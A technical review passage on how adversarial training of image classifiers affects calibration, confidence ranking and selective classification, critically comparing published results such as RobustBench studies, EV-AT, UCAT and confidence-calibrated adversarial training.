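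Robust overfitting is the best evidence that training can also discard information that is not brittle. Robust accuracy on new images falls by several points late in training, so the network must have lost something that helped it under attack, plausibly shared features.

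## Whether robust training improves or harms calibration

A network that separates the classes less well can still be well calibrated if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy. Adversarial training usually lowers both, and researchers disagree about which falls further. One large comparison found robust networks better calibrated than ordinary ones, while a larger one found a slight tendency for them to be worse calibrated. Much of the disagreement arises because robust training often changes the direction of the error, from overconfidence to underconfidence.

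### Two comparisons of published networks

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same designs. They report these average calibration errors on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Ordinary networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.4% | 18.9% |
| Attacked with PGD | 68.1% | 26.9% |
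| Attacked with Square Attack | 66.4% | 21.3% |

The clean figure for ordinary networks is too high to be the usual ECE. These networks label about 95 percent of clean images correctly. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, which here can't exceed about 5 percent. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports 2.5 percent for an ordinary wide residual network. Grabinski and colleagues define ECE with an exponent p, and larger values of p give more weight to the worst bins, which may explain the higher figure.

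Their claim about overconfidence is better supported. They measure overconfidence as the average confidence of wrong predictions, which was consistently lower in robust networks. They also state that robust networks are not always better calibrated, especially on clean images. The comparison isn't entirely even, because some of the robust networks had extra training data and none of the ordinary ones did.

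Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, evaluated 326 ImageNet networks, including eleven pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The average calibration error was 0.0056 for the ordinary networks and 0.0068 for the robust ones. This is weak evidence of harm, because a difference this large would occur by chance more than one time in ten if adversarial training had no effect (p between 0.1 and 0.2). The fall in accuracy for the same pairs, from 82 to 74 percent, is significant at the 5 percent level. Hesse and colleagues call the rise in calibration error a trend and leave it out of their summary conclusion on adversarial training, but an appendix states that adversarial training impairs calibration, which is more than the test supports.

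Their score also combines ECE with the adaptive calibration error, by taking the geometric mean of the two. The adaptive error is tiny because it averages over all 1,000 class probabilities, most of which are close to zero. With an ECE of 5 percent, for example, a score of 0.0056 implies an adaptive error of about 0.06 percent. The score doesn't show which of the two errors changed, or whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident.

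Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration error across all 326 networks. This is weak evidence about the effect of adversarial training, since AutoAttack defeats nearly all of these networks.

To find out why their result differed from Grabinski and colleagues', they repeated the comparison with three similar pairs: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wide ResNet-50. The average ECE was 27.22 percent for the ordinary networks and 8.76 percent for the robust ones, which agrees with the earlier finding. But the same appendix reports an average of only 3.96 percent for ordinary ResNets in another comparison, apparently of five networks that include a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. If those two were the same trained networks in both comparisons, the wide ResNet-50 would need an ECE of at least 62 percent to bring the average up to 27.22 percent. More likely,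 the comparisons used different trained versions of the same designs. If so, the apparent benefit of robust training may depend heavily on which ordinary version is used.

### Less overconfident but worse calibrated

A network can become less overconfident, as Grabinski and colleagues measure it, while its ECE rises. Let o be the average confidence of wrong predictions, and u the average amount by which the confidence of right predictions falls short of 1. Then

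average confidence − accuracy = o · (share wrong) − u · (share right)

and the ECE is at least as large as this difference, whatever its sign. Suppose an ordinary network is right 95 percent of the time, with a confidence of 0.99 when it is right and 0.80 when it is wrong. Its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 3 points. A robust network might be right 85 percent of the time, with confidences of 0.70 and 0.45. Its wrong predictions are much less confident, but its average confidence is 19 points below its accuracy, so its ECE is at least 19 percent.

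Real robust networks are often underconfident. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) measured the signed calibration error of 23 networks from RobustBench and found 21 of them underconfident on clean images. The 15 CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident by 19 percentage points on average, and the worst by 39 points. That network labels 86 percent of images correctly with an average confidence of about 47 percent. Ledda and colleagues tested no ordinary networks, but these errors are much larger than the ECE of 2 to 5 percent others have measured for ordinary networks on CIFAR-10.

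Their ImageNet results also suggest why the choice of networks affected Hesse and colleagues' results. The four ResNets ranged from 1 point overconfident to 11 points underconfident, while the four newer networks, Swin and ConvNeXt, were underconfident by 16 to 19 points. All three pairs in the small comparison by Hesse and colleagues were ResNets, but nine of the eleven pairs in the broader one were newer designs. The design itself may not be the cause, because the newer networks were also trained differently, with more data augmentation and averaged weights.

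Adversarial training can also leave a network overconfident. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD and found an ECE of 7.7 percent, almost all of it overconfidence. Ordinary training gave 4.7 percent, also overconfidence. Robust overfitting is a plausible reason. When a network labels nearly all its attacked training images correctly, training pushes its confidence up, and that confidence may carry over to new images better than its accuracy does. Many RobustBench networks use extra data or averaged weights, which reduce overfitting.

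### Where underconfidence comes from

Ledda and colleagues offer a proof for two classes. Let z be the true probability of class A for an image, and α the probability that the network gives it. They assume that an attacker can lower the probability of whichever label is correct by a fixed amount β. The average loss under attack is then

−z · ln(α − β) − (1 − z) · ln(1 − α − β)

which is lowest at

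α = z − β · (2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best output is 0.74, which is closer to 0.5 than the true probability is. Adversarial training therefore raises entropy even with unlimited data.

This result is less general than it looks because β is fixed. With z = 0.99, the formula gives α = 0.79, because the network must leave class B a probability above 0.2 for the rare cases in which B is correct and the attacker lowers its probability. A real attacker can't take 0.2 from a probability of 0.01. If the label is certain, the second term disappears and the loss is lowest at α = 1, with no underconfidence. The proof therefore fits ambiguous images better than photographs whose labels are almost certain. Ledda and colleagues also caution that the proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium.

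Chiron and colleagues have an explanation that doesn't require ambiguous labels. A robust network's logits must change slowly as the image changes, which limits the network's confidence near the decision boundary. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that a network with Lipschitz constant L has a logit margin of at most √2 · L · d on an image at distance d from the boundary. With L = 1 and d = 1, the margin is at most 1.41 and the confidence at most 0.80, even if the label is obvious.

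They tested this by training networks with a fixed upper limit on L. AutoAttack here uses an ℓ2 distance of 0.5:

| Limit on L | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | ECE | Main direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 23.0% | underconfident |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 13.5% | underconfident |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 3.2% | underconfident |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 1.6% | overconfident |
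| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 5.5% | overconfident |

Tightening the limit on slope moves the networks steadily from overconfidence to underconfidence. It doesn't always add robustness, since the network with L = 1 is less accurate and less robust than the one with L = 4. These networks are also less robust than the adversarially trained ResNet-18, which has 61.9 percent accuracy under the same attack. So a limit on slope can cause underconfidence, but robustness doesn't require it.

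### What a fitted temperature can correct

If nearly all the calibration error is in one direction, temperature scaling should remove much of it. Ledda and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that has 92 percent accuracy but an average confidence of about 60 percent. If every prediction had that confidence and the nine wrong classes were tied, a temperature of 0.56 would raise the confidence to 92 percent.

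A temperature fitted on clean images may not suit attacked ones. The same network has 68 percent accuracy under attack. Suppose its confidence there is 50 percent, making it underconfident by 18 points. With the same assumption about the wrong classes, dividing the logits by 0.56 raises that confidence to 85 percent, making the network overconfident by 17 points. A single temperature can't calibrate both clean and attacked images unless confidence falls along with accuracy under attack. The results of comparing robust and ordinary networks can therefore depend on whether the test images are clean and whether the researchers rescaled the outputs. Grabinski and colleagues and Ledda and colleagues used the softmax outputs without rescaling them.

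### Attacks that aim at confidence

An attacker may want to change a network's confidence instead of its label. Lowering confidence could flood human reviewers with easy cases, and raising it could keep doubtful cases away from them. Ledda and colleagues ran PGD for 150 steps with two different targets. To raise confidence, the attack moves the output towards complete certainty in the class already predicted. To lower confidence, it moves the output towards equal probabilities for all classes. These are the calibration errors for some of the networks, in percentage points, with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet:

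| Robust network | Clean images | Attack to lower confidence | Attack to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 9 under | 22 under | 6 over |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 39 under | 44 under | 29 under |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6 under | 20 under | 20 over |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 19 under | 31 under | 1 under |

Most of the CIFAR-10 networks remained underconfident even when the attack raised their confidence. Ledda and colleagues count this as robustness, but a network whose confidence starts 39 points too low can become much more confident without becoming overconfident.

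Ledda and colleagues also measure the "uncertainty span", the difference in entropy between the outputs under the two attacks. Among CIFAR-10 networks with reliable results, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 (the highest possible entropy is 2.30). The ResNet-18 that was underconfident by 39 points had the smallest span. The measure favours low confidence, because a high enough temperature makes every output almost uniform and shrinks the span to nearly zero. One other network had a span of only 0.15, but they mark it as unreliable because its design is known to interfere with gradient attacks.

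Resistance to label changes doesn't guarantee stable confidence. With two classes, an attacker who can lower the confidence to 0.51 gets within 0.0002 of the maximum entropy without changing the label, although Ledda and colleagues are right that reaching the maximum itself requires reaching the decision boundary. The network with the largest span, 0.92, had 63.9 percent robust accuracy, more than several networks with smaller spans.

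Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, designed an attack that lowers confidence while keeping the prediction correct. It looks for the perturbation that minimises

−ln p_y + λ · CE(u, p)

where CE(u, p) is the cross-entropy of the output p measured against the uniform distribution u. With K classes, the ideal output for the attacker gives the true class a probability of

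(1 + λ/K) / (1 + λ)

For ten classes and λ = 5, the output is 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each wrong class. Label smoothing with γ = 0.83 has the same target output, but here the attacker produces it by changing the image. In one example, an ImageNet network's confidence in the correct label "Samoyed" fell from 40.1 to 2.3 percent.

With ε = 0.03, the attack made an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 underconfident by 69 points. Perturbations made for one network had almost no such effect on networks of other designs, so an attacker would probably need access to the network itself.

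### Training for robustness and calibration together

In the same paper, Cheng and colleagues turn the attack into a training method. Inverse adversarial training trains the network on the low-confidence images with their correct labels, which teaches it to stay confident when someone perturbs an image it already labels correctly. They report that a network trained with both this method and ordinary adversarial training was as robust to PGD as one trained with adversarial training alone, and that the inverse attack did little to reduce its confidence.

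These results are preliminary. The paper reports them mostly as curves, two of its results tables are empty, and a drafting note remains in the text. Overconfidence and underconfidence also cancel out in its calibration score, so a network that is 20 points overconfident on half its predictions and 20 points underconfident on the rest would score zero, the same as a perfectly calibrated network.

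Qin and colleagues use robustness to decide how much to smooth each label. They ranked test images by the size of the perturbation needed to change the network's prediction and divided them into ten groups. Networks were most overconfident on easily attacked images and well calibrated on the most robust ones, although the most vulnerable ImageNet images were an exception.

Their method, adaptive label smoothing, divides the training and validation images in the same way. After each pass through the data, it updates the target probability t of the true class in each group:

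t ← t − α · (confidence − accuracy)

where α is a step size, and confidence and accuracy come from the matching validation group. If confidence is 0.90, accuracy 0.70 and α = 0.1, the target falls from 1 to 0.98. It keeps falling until the two agree. These are the resulting ECEs for a wide residual network:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
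| Uniform label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| Adaptive label smoothing | 0.64% | 2.27% |

Qin and colleagues used a smaller network for CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions. On these images, the ECE fell from 16.7 percent with ordinary training to 10.1 percent with uniform smoothing and 6.4 percent with adaptive smoothing, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The method trains only on clean images. Its gain in calibration shows that vulnerability to attack helps to locate overconfidence, but it does not show that the resulting network resists attack.

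*Too Sharp, Too Sure* adds robustness terms to the training loss. According to its theory, once a network labels every training image correctly, its ECE on those images lies between Q/K and (K − 1) · Q, where K is the number of classes, Q is the average of e^(−m) and m is the logit margin. Training can therefore bring this ECE close to zero by enlarging the margins. Misclassified test images have negative margins, so the same training can leave the network overconfident on new images.

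The proposed loss, CalMO, tries to keep margins large around each training image:

−ln p_y + 0.5 · KL(p‖p′) + 0.01 · ‖∇ₓm‖²

The middle term is the TRADES penalty with a small weight, and the last one penalises margins that change quickly with the image. The experiments use a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and four optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates:

| Optimiser | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, CalMO | ECE, ordinary loss | ECE, CalMO |
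|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.1% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.2% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.7% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 85.0% | 85.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Muon gains the most, as the theory would predict, because it produces unusually large training margins and nearly zero training ECE but remains overconfident on test images. The rise in accuracy doesn't contradict the drop usually seen with TRADES, because the penalty here is weak and training lasts only about 26 passes through the data. Even the best network is therefore far below the 95 percent accuracy that longer ordinary training can reach. With SGD, the last term alone gave an ECE of 5.3 percent, slightly lower than the complete loss. These calibration results don't establish how well the networks withstand an attack.

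LiST, the method of Chiron and colleagues, makes calibration decide how tightly to limit the network's slope. Dividing a finished network's logits by T divides its Lipschitz constant by T without making it more robust, whereas training under a tighter limit changes what the network learns. After each pass through the data, LiST finds the best temperature T on held-out images and updates the limit:

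L ← L / T

T is above 1 when the network is overconfident, which tightens the limit, and below 1 when it is underconfident, which loosens the limit. On CIFAR-10, the limit settled near 35 whether it started at 0.01 or 10. Training then continues with the limit fixed and the held-out images added to the training set.

The resulting network had an ECE of 0.8 percent, 86.6 percent clean accuracy and 43.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network had almost the same clean accuracy, 87.0 percent, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.9 percent, nearly 19 points higher. A version of LiST that requires wider margins in training reached 53.0 percent under AutoAttack with an ECE of 1.2 percent, but its clean accuracy was only 76.9 percent.

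Chiron and colleagues compared the networks without temperature scaling because they wanted to know how well calibrated each method is without correction. For someone choosing a network to use, this makes adversarial training look worse than it needs to, because its calibration error was almost entirely overconfidence, which a fitted temperature would probably reduce. LiST offers in return a proven guarantee that, for 34.5 percent of test images, no perturbation within an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 can make the prediction wrong.

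### Adding entropy to the loss

An entropy regulariser lowers confidence, so its effect on raw calibration depends on how confident the network was without it. Even without adversarial training, label smoothing has improved calibration in some experiments and worsened it in others. Qin and colleagues chose the smoothing strength on validation images and found that label smoothing cut the ECE by more than half on both CIFAR datasets. In Chiron and colleagues' experiments, it raised the ECE from 4.7 to 6.0 percent, because a network that had been overconfident by 4.7 points became underconfident by 4.8.

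Confidence-calibrated adversarial training trains a network to make confident predictions on clean images and uncertain ones on attacked images. Qin and colleagues measured its expected calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images as 2.37 percent, only slightly below the 2.49 percent for ordinary training. On clean CIFAR-100 images, it made calibration worse, with an error of 7.95 percent compared with 6.11 percent for ordinary training.

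Cheng and colleagues found that the same method's calibration error under PGD attack was close to zero, regardless of its accuracy. A network that classifies only 10 percent of attacked images correctly can achieve this by always reporting 10 percent confidence.

The other method, adversarial calibration entropy, adds a term that limits confidence on perturbed images. In the same tests, it was about as robust to PGD as ordinary adversarial training, but it was underconfident even under attack.

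Strong entropy maximisation should have a similar effect, since with λ = 2 and ten classes the loss is minimised at a confidence of only 0.33. Most of the RobustBench networks that Ledda and colleagues tested were already underconfident, so the entropy reward would probably make their raw ECE worse. The overfitted network that Chiron and colleagues trained was overconfident by 7.6 points, and a small reward could help a network like that. In both cases, a fitted temperature could have much of the same effect. To show that the reward itself improves calibration, one would have to train the same robust network with and without it, fit a temperature to each, and compare the remaining calibration errors on clean and attacked images.

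## Whether confidence still separates right from wrong answers

Fitting a temperature can make a network's average confidence match its accuracy, but deciding which answers to trust also requires wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones. Selective classification depends on this ordering because it sends answers below a confidence threshold to a fallback, such as a human reviewer.

### Accepting the most confident answers first

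Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets three wrong. The table lists its answers from most to least confident, and each row shows the result of accepting that answer and all those above it. Coverage is the share of images whose answers are accepted.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers | Accepted errors as a share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
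| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.85 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.70 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.65 | right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.55 | right | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.40 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Someone who can tolerate one wrong answer in five can accept six of these answers. If the three errors came last, the same person could accept eight.

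Sournac and colleagues summarise the whole range of thresholds with AUGRC, the area under the last column when plotted against coverage. They prefer it to the area under the error rate because a rare mistake at very high confidence distorts it less. Here the area is 11.5 percent, and lower is better. It splits exactly into two parts, where a is the accuracy:

AUGRC = (1 − a)²/2 + a(1 − a)(1 − AUROC)

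The (1 − a)²/2 term of the AUGRC depends only on how many answers are wrong, and here it equals 4.5 percent. The rest depends on how confidence ranks the answers. Of the 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, 7 give the wrong answer the higher confidence, so the AUROC is 0.67 and these misrankings add 7 percentage points. A method can therefore improve its AUGRC by making fewer mistakes, even if its confidence separates right from wrong answers less well.

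Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a classifier's accuracy at each coverage with the accuracy it would have under a perfect ordering, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one. A perfect ordering makes no errors until coverage exceeds the classifier's overall accuracy a, and has accuracy a/c at any higher coverage c. At 70 percent coverage, the classifier in the table is 29 points less accurate than a perfect ordering would make it. They attribute such gaps to ambiguous images, limited models, poor ranking, small samples, and flaws in training or changes in the data.

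Recalibration does nothing about poor ranking if it only stretches or compresses the confidence scale. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap m between the larger and the smaller logit:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

At any temperature T, a larger difference between the two logits gives higher confidence. If that difference is 3 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right answer, their confidences are 0.95 and 0.73 at T = 1, and 0.82 and 0.62 at T = 2. Every threshold that accepts the right answer also accepts the wrong one. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a longer work that includes the same research, concludes more generally that a calibration method that preserves the order of the scores can't close the gap.

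### A benchmark of robust training methods

The benchmark that Sournac and colleagues released in July 2026 tests whether adversarial training preserves this order. They trained a wide residual network and a smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three random seeds for each setting. They repeated the training with four kinds of data augmentation: basic augmentation, Cutout (which masks part of each image), AutoAugment (which applies learned combinations of changes) and AugMix (which is designed to improve robustness to corruptions). They tested the networks on clean images, images with 15 types of corruption, and images attacked with PGD or AutoAttack, mostly at an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255.

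The methods include ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, each with and without AWP's perturbation of the weights. IKL-AT replaces the KL divergence in TRADES with a modified version and also perturbs the weights. TRADES-EMFF adds estimates of uncertainty from several sets of features. EV-AT is the authors' own method. These are the results for the wide network on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation:

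| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | AUGRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.868 | 0.975 | 12.3% |
| Adversarial training with AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 0.851 | 0.966 | 11.6% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 0.799 | 0.930 | 12.8% |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 0.810 | 0.939 | 11.3% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.814 | 0.932 | 11.3% |
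| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 0.801 | 0.932 | 14.0% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.857 | 0.970 | 10.7% |

Four established methods, TRADES, IKL-AT and the two with AWP, are more robust than ordinary adversarial training, but their confidence separates right from wrong answers less well. For IKL-AT and the two with AWP, this holds with all four augmentations. TRADES-EMFF is worse than ordinary adversarial training on both measures here, even though it models uncertainty explicitly.

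IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP have the best (lowest) AUGRC under attack of the six established methods, although Sournac and colleagues cite both as comparatively weak on this measure. For IKL-AT, bad ranking adds 1.7 points, compared with 0.6 for ordinary adversarial training, but its fewer errors lower AUGRC by 2.1 points. Averaged over the four augmentations, IKL-AT's AUGRC is lower than that of ordinary adversarial training under attack (11.8 percent compared with 12.5) but higher on clean images (4.2 percent compared with 3.2) because of its worse ranking.

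They also conclude that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong answers under attack. With AugMix, for example, a user who accepts at most 5 percent errors can use only 26 percent of the answers from TRADES with AWP and 23 percent of those from IKL-AT. But these percentages are low partly because nearly half the answers are wrong. The AUROC under AutoAttack is at least 0.90 for every method on the wide CIFAR-10 network, which is higher than on clean images.

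The results under 100-step PGD support their conclusion better. IKL-AT labels about 60 percent of images correctly under this attack, more than under AutoAttack, yet with Cutout its AUGRC rises from 12.1 to 14.1 percent. These figures imply an AUROC of only about 0.75. The difference probably arises because the standard AutoAttack program returns the original image when its attacks fail, so the model keeps the confidence it had on the clean image. PGD perturbs every image, which lowers confidence in right answers and can raise it in wrong ones. Results under AutoAttack alone may therefore make confidence look better at separating right from wrong answers than it is.

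### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues' method, EV-AT, has the network output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. For each class k, the network produces a non-negative amount of evidence e_k, and the distribution has the parameters

α_k = e_k + 1

The sum S of these parameters determines how tightly the distribution is concentrated. The distribution's mean, α/S, gives the class probabilities used for prediction. With evidence of 6, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and bird, the parameters are 7, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Parameters of 70, 20 and 10 give the same probabilities with much more certainty.

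For each training image, the attack runs PGD to find the perturbation that changes the logarithms of these parameters most. It doesn't use the label. The network then minimises

evidence loss on the clean image + β · D(ln α, ln α′)

where α′ is the output on the attacked image, D is the modified KL divergence from IKL-AT, and β is 20. The evidence loss rewards a high probability for the true class and penalises evidence for the others. The alignment term D works like the TRADES penalty, except that it also responds to changes in the total evidence.

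Alignment can help with ranking because it limits which answers an attacker can change. If an attack changes no parameter's logarithm by more than ρ, it can change the predicted class only where the two largest parameters differ by a factor of at most e^(2ρ), or 1.22 for ρ = 0.1. An answer this close to a tie has an entropy of at least about 0.69, so a threshold on entropy can reject it. Training encourages these changes in the logarithms to be small, but it doesn't guarantee any particular ρ on new images.

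EV-AT uses predictive entropy, the entropy of the mean probabilities, to decide which answers to reject. In the example, it is 0.80 for both sets of parameters, so the total evidence has no direct effect on rejection. Any gain from EV-AT in this test must come from how the evidence affects training.

Averaged over augmentations and over clean and attacked images, EV-AT has an accuracy of 71.8 percent and an AUGRC of 6.5 percent, compared with 70.3 and 7.7 percent for the best established method, TRADES with AWP. Most of the difference in AUGRC comes from better ranking of answers by confidence, and the rest from fewer errors. Under AutoAttack, however, EV-AT's ranking is slightly worse than that of ordinary adversarial training with three of the four augmentations, though much better than that of IKL-AT.

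EV-AT's lead is smaller under 100-step PGD. With Cutout augmentation, and with entropy as the score for every method, its AUGRC is 13.1 percent, compared with 13.4 percent for TRADES with AWP. On CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, IKL-AT does better than EV-AT, with a robust accuracy of 30.8 percent compared with 27.8 percent, and an average AUGRC of 17.5 percent compared with 18.0 percent.

Sournac and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using AugMix. These figures are averages over clean and attacked images:

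| Version of EV-AT | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.5% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on clean images | 69.6% | 7.9% |
| No perturbation of the weights | 68.5% | 8.2% |
| Alignment of α instead of ln α | 67.3% | 10.3% |
| Attack on cross-entropy instead of the parameters | 71.3% | 6.4% |

Aligning logarithms clearly matters, but the special attack doesn't seem to, since an ordinary cross-entropy attack gives a slightly better AUGRC. EV-AT also perturbs the weights, as IKL-AT does, and without this step its AUGRC is worse than the 7.9 percent of ordinary adversarial training.

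### Can a network report its own uncertainty?

A more basic objection is that evidential methods may not represent uncertainty faithfully. Each training image has a single label, which gives little information about how certain the network should be of its probabilities. Theorists have shown that no loss of the usual kind is lowest only when a network represents this second level of uncertainty faithfully. For example, apart from the penalty on wrong evidence, the evidence loss as Sournac and colleagues write it equals −ln(α_y/S). This is the same for the parameters 7, 2, 1 and 70, 20, 10, so the label can't show whether the total, S, should be 10 or 100.

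Sournac and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but answer that rejection only requires scores that rank predictions well, which evidential scores often do in practice. This is a reasonable defence of EV-AT, especially since predictive entropy ignores the total, S, but it would not justify reading S as a measure of the network's epistemic uncertainty.

### When an attack makes a network more certain

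An attack sometimes lowers a model's uncertainty when it would be expected to raise it. CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, can classify images from datasets it has never trained on by comparing each image with a short description of every class. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with ε = 1/255. Accuracy collapsed, and predictive entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty, also fell on most of the datasets.

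*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports a similar pattern in other image classifiers. Using confidence to tell clean images from images attacked with PGD at ε = 2/255 gave an AUROC of 0.37, which is below 0.5 because the attacked images tended to have higher confidence. Checking whether the prediction stayed the same under six mild changes, such as a small rotation or blur, gave an AUROC of 0.83. On clean images, however, this check was worse than confidence at finding wrong answers. An attacker who knows about the check can also evade it, although fewer attacks then succeed.

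Lu and colleagues' remedy, UCAT, treats CLIP's output as a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

α_k = exp( (s_k + 1) / 0.07 )

where s_k, between −1 and 1, is the similarity between the image and the description of class k. Training changes only the part of CLIP that processes images. It minimises the cross-entropy on the attacked image plus a weighted divergence, KL(Dir(α′)‖Dir(α)), between the attacked and the clean distribution. As in EV-AT, this preserves both the relations between classes and the total evidence, whereas comparing softmax outputs would ignore the total.

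They fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny ImageNet and averaged accuracy over the 16 datasets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| With alignment of softmax outputs | 45.0% | 29.1% |
| With alignment of Dirichlet distributions (UCAT) | 54.2% | 30.6% |
| UCAT with the divergence reversed | 36.7% | 24.4% |

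UCAT recovers about half of the clean accuracy that adversarial fine-tuning loses. The robust accuracies may be somewhat too high, because they were measured with a reduced version of AutoAttack that has two gradient-based attacks. Lu and colleagues report that at ε = 2/255 their method has a lower ECE than the alternatives and separates right from wrong predictions better, but they give no exact values. They also rescale the evidence before measuring uncertainty and state that this can't affect how predictions rank by uncertainty. With more than two classes the ranking may change, for the same reason that a temperature can reorder predictions.

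### Teaching low confidence on perturbed images

EV-AT and UCAT train a network to keep its output stable under attack. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, do the opposite and train it to become uncertain, so that a threshold can reject attacked images. Their attack looks for the perturbation δ that gives any wrong class the highest confidence. The training target for the attacked image is

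λ · label + (1 − λ) · uniform distribution, with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^10

The target probability of the true class falls quickly with distance from the clean image. With ten classes, it is 1 on the clean image, 0.41 at a tenth of ε, and close to 0.10 at half of ε. Half of each batch is clean images with ordinary labels, which keeps the network confident on clean images. Stutz and colleagues hoped that the network would also stay uncertain beyond ε and under kinds of attack it had not seen in training, since a near-uniform prediction is easier to extrapolate than a confident one.

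They support the idea with a problem with only two inputs, ε apart, that have different labels. Ordinary adversarial training has to give both inputs the same label, so it gets one wrong, while their method can label both correctly. This removes the loss of clean accuracy, but the network is still vulnerable because an attacker can turn one input into the other. A network that accepts both clean inputs must also accept the altered one.

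In their experiments, they set the threshold to accept 99 percent of the clean images that a network labels correctly. They then measured the error rate among accepted images, taking the worst result from seven attacks with many restarts. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial training also used half clean images:

| Test | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated | TRADES |
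|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 15.5% | 6.7% | 13.2% |
| ℓ∞ distance 0.03, as in training | 62.7% | 68.4% | 43.5% |
| ℓ∞ distance 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 81.0% |
| ℓ2 distance 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% | 70.9% |
| Up to 10 changed pixels | 74.4% | 23.0% | 36.9% |

The method helps with clean images and unfamiliar kinds of attack, but not with the attack used in training. TRADES does much better against that attack, partly because it used a much larger network. An error rate of 52.2 percent under the ℓ2 attack is still far from safe. Rejections don't count as errors, so an attacker could also force the network to pass many images to the fallback without raising the error rate.

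The method is also difficult to test. On SVHN, the most successful single attack run gave an error rate of 23.6 percent, but combining all the runs raised it to 39.1 percent. For ordinary adversarial training, the two rates were 52.1 and 56.0 percent. Separate runs against the method found such different errors that a longer search may well find more. Later evaluations of the method's calibration by Qin and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues had mixed results, but calibration error doesn't measure whether a threshold would have rejected the wrong answers.

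## Whether the gains from entropy survive strong attacks

A method that changes a network's confidence can make PGD attacks less effective without making the network robust, a problem known as gradient masking. The measured robustness of networks trained with entropy maximisation or label smoothing therefore depends heavily on the attack used.

### Entropy without adversarial training

Early results were promising. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that label smoothing alone made networks more robust to several attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and more accurate on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues reported that label smoothing combined with random noise often made networks more robust than adversarial training did, without training on attacked images.

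Jin and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks with longer attacks. They used an entropy weight of 2 and a label smoothing strength that gives the same ideal output. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Ordinary | Entropy maximisation | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 94.7% | 95.2% | 86.5% |
| 10-step PGD | 0.0% | 37.5% | 46.1% | 48.9% |
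| 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 14.6% | 23.1% | 44.6% |
| 40-step PGD | 0.0% | 5.0% | 6.3% | 43.0% |
| Transferred images | 7.6% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 63.9% |

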